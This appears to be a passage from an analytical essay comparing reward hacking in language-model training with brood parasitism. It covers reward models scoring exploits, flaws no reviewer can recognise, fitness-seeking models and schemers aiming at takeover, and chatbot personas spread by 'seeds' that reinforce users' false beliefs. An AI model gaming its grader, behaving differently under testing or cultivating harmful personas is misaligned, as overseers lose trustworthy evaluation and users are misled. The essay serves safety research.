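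A fixed reward model is more vulnerable than the male wasps that orchids deceive. The wasps learn to avoid places where flowers have fooled them, but a fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. An orchid also has to attract many males, so its scent can only fit what those males have in common. A language model may be trained against a single reward model throughout, so it can fit that reward model's individual flaws.

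*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that AI models should be much more likely than evolved animals to do what they were selected to do, because evolution keeps changing what it selects for, whereas developers training an AI model to classify pictures always select for correct classification. This is reasonable if the grader measures the right thing. If it relies on a flawed proxy, a constant standard gives training more time to produce models that exploit the flaw, and exploiting it is part of what those models were selected to do.

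When the reward model is retrained on the language model's latest answers, it becomes more like a cuckoo's host, because each side now changes in response to the other. But a warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood even if it never detects the cuckoo, so selection can favour any change that prevents the loss. No comparable loss follows when a reward model gives a bad answer a high score. Retraining corrects the error only if the people who compare the new answers can see what is wrong with them.

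Suppose 100 exploits raise the score, and people can recognize 90 of them. If each retraining removes half of the recognizable ones, about 11 of those will remain after three retrainings. The other 10, such as a security flaw that no reviewer can find, would survive any number of such retrainings. After three, the total has fallen from 100 to about 21, which is a large improvement, but the share that people cannot recognize has risen from a tenth to nearly half.

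Developers can respond to an exploit in more ways than a host can, provided someone notices it. A warbler population can change only through the variants that arise in it, whereas developers can replace the reward model, add a new kind of check or stop the training. They can also study the exploit and remove the feature that makes it work, as a manufacturer did when it stopped making electric-fence insulators red.

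Replacing the grader may have less effect on a model that has learned to seek high scores in general. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "fitness-seeking" for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. It predicts that such models would need only a little training to pursue a new target, or perhaps just a description of the new reward.

Redwood Research sees this partly as an opportunity, because developers could quickly direct such a model towards a better measure. Its main near-term worry is work that is good only in ways someone can check. Cuckoo finch eggs are a close parallel because they lack the scribbles that prinias seem to ignore. In AI safety research, however, the unchecked features may matter most.

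### Exploits without a separate lineage

A cuckoo has its own descendants, which a warbler can influence only by rejecting eggs or chicks. The developers' algorithm, by contrast, changes a trained model directly, and a high score does not give the model offspring. A model that exploits its grader's mistake may not gain anything from it, so the model need not be an exploiter in the strict sense.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that whether we should fear a machine that surpassed human intelligence depends crucially on how it came about. Natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, so he asks whether the machine evolved that way. AI training is more like selective breeding, in which a person decides which animals reproduce. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations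 the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails, a result that Soubki and colleagues cite as a warning.

Floppy ears are harmless and did not help the foxes pass Belyaev's test, but a breeder's control does not prevent exploits. A fox that was calm only during testing would have passed as easily as a tame one. An algorithm also evolved pictures that excite single cells in macaques' brains, which is further evidence that a fitted exploit does not require a separate lineage.

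An exploit is harder to get rid of when the exploiter has its own reproductive interest. If one host species evolves a good defence, parasites that use other hosts continue to breed. People who try to raise their websites' search rankings also have their own reasons to try again after every change to the search engine. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* mentions a period when most changes to Google's search were meant to make such gaming harder. An ordinary exploit in a language model has no comparable exploiter, so developers may be able to train it away without resistance once they recognize it.

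A fitness-seeking model is an intermediate case, since it acts to score well. Redwood Research contrasts it with a "classic schemer", an intelligent adversary with a unified aim that requires control of the world's resources. Separate instances of a fitness-seeking model would usually not share a goal, and one might report another's cheating to earn a reward.

This makes a coordinated takeover less likely, but it does not protect graders. Honeyguides destroy one another's eggs but still parasitize their hosts. Redwood Research also warns that fitness-seeking may not last, because one instance could adopt a more ambitious goal while in use and pass it to others through shared memory. The post describes its analysis as speculative, and the honeyguide case is not evidence of how likely this is.

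### Personas as parasites

Some writers have described AI as parasitic in a more literal sense. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts for users who had become devoted to a persona, a character that a chatbot takes on. These personas talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Many users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some also shared "spores", files that let a particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half of her attempts produced such a persona.

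Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and notes that parasites in nature do not usually intend harm. She thinks most of the cases are parasitic in this sense, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs, but the effects she found ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the users may believe they are helping sentient beings in a precarious position, which would be misguided altruism and not parasitism. It could be both, since a warbler feeding a cuckoo is also giving ordinary care to the wrong recipient. Whether it is parasitism depends on whether anything persists because of the mistake.

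Seeds could persist in this way because people copy them, and the ones people copy most could become more common. They therefore have something closer to a cuckoo's lineage than an exploit in a reward model does. But Lopez did not measure how often people copied different seeds or whether successful ones replaced the rest, so her evidence that personas spread does not show that selection shaped them to do so.

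Her dates also suggest another cause, a change in the model. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, soon after a 27 March update to ChatGPT 4o, the model that started the vast majority of them. Gradual spread between users seems less likely to produce such a sudden rise. If training had rewarded the model for holding users' attention, it could have learned to produce mystical talk for people who respond to it, without any seeds. Seeds might still have helped the personas reach other models.

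*Persona Parasitology*, by Raymond Douglas, works out what would follow if the parasite image were right. Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that spreads through people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincere and kind while the pattern behind it did harm. The harm should depend on how the pattern spreads. If it relies on a long private relationship, the user has to stay well enough to continue, but if it spreads through text in future training data, the user is needed only until the text is online.

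Douglas's comparison with cuckoos is less exact. He describes the cuckoo as a generalist that can adapt its strategy to its target, but a female common cuckoo lays one type of egg throughout her life. A bronze-cuckoo chick that adjusts its call to its host would be a better example. Douglas also lists reasons the analogy might fail. Patterns of text can mix more freely than genes, language models can reason about what works, and companies keep replacing the models that carry the patterns. People also control the training, while no host has that kind of control over its parasite.

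Douglas argues that if selection is strong, personas should divide into distinct types suited to different ways of spreading, and attempts to suppress them should lead to subtler ones within months. He wrote that if personas still looked much the same in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection, and so against his view. Researchers could now test this by comparing posts from 2025 and 2026, if they separated changes in the seeds from changes in the models that run them.
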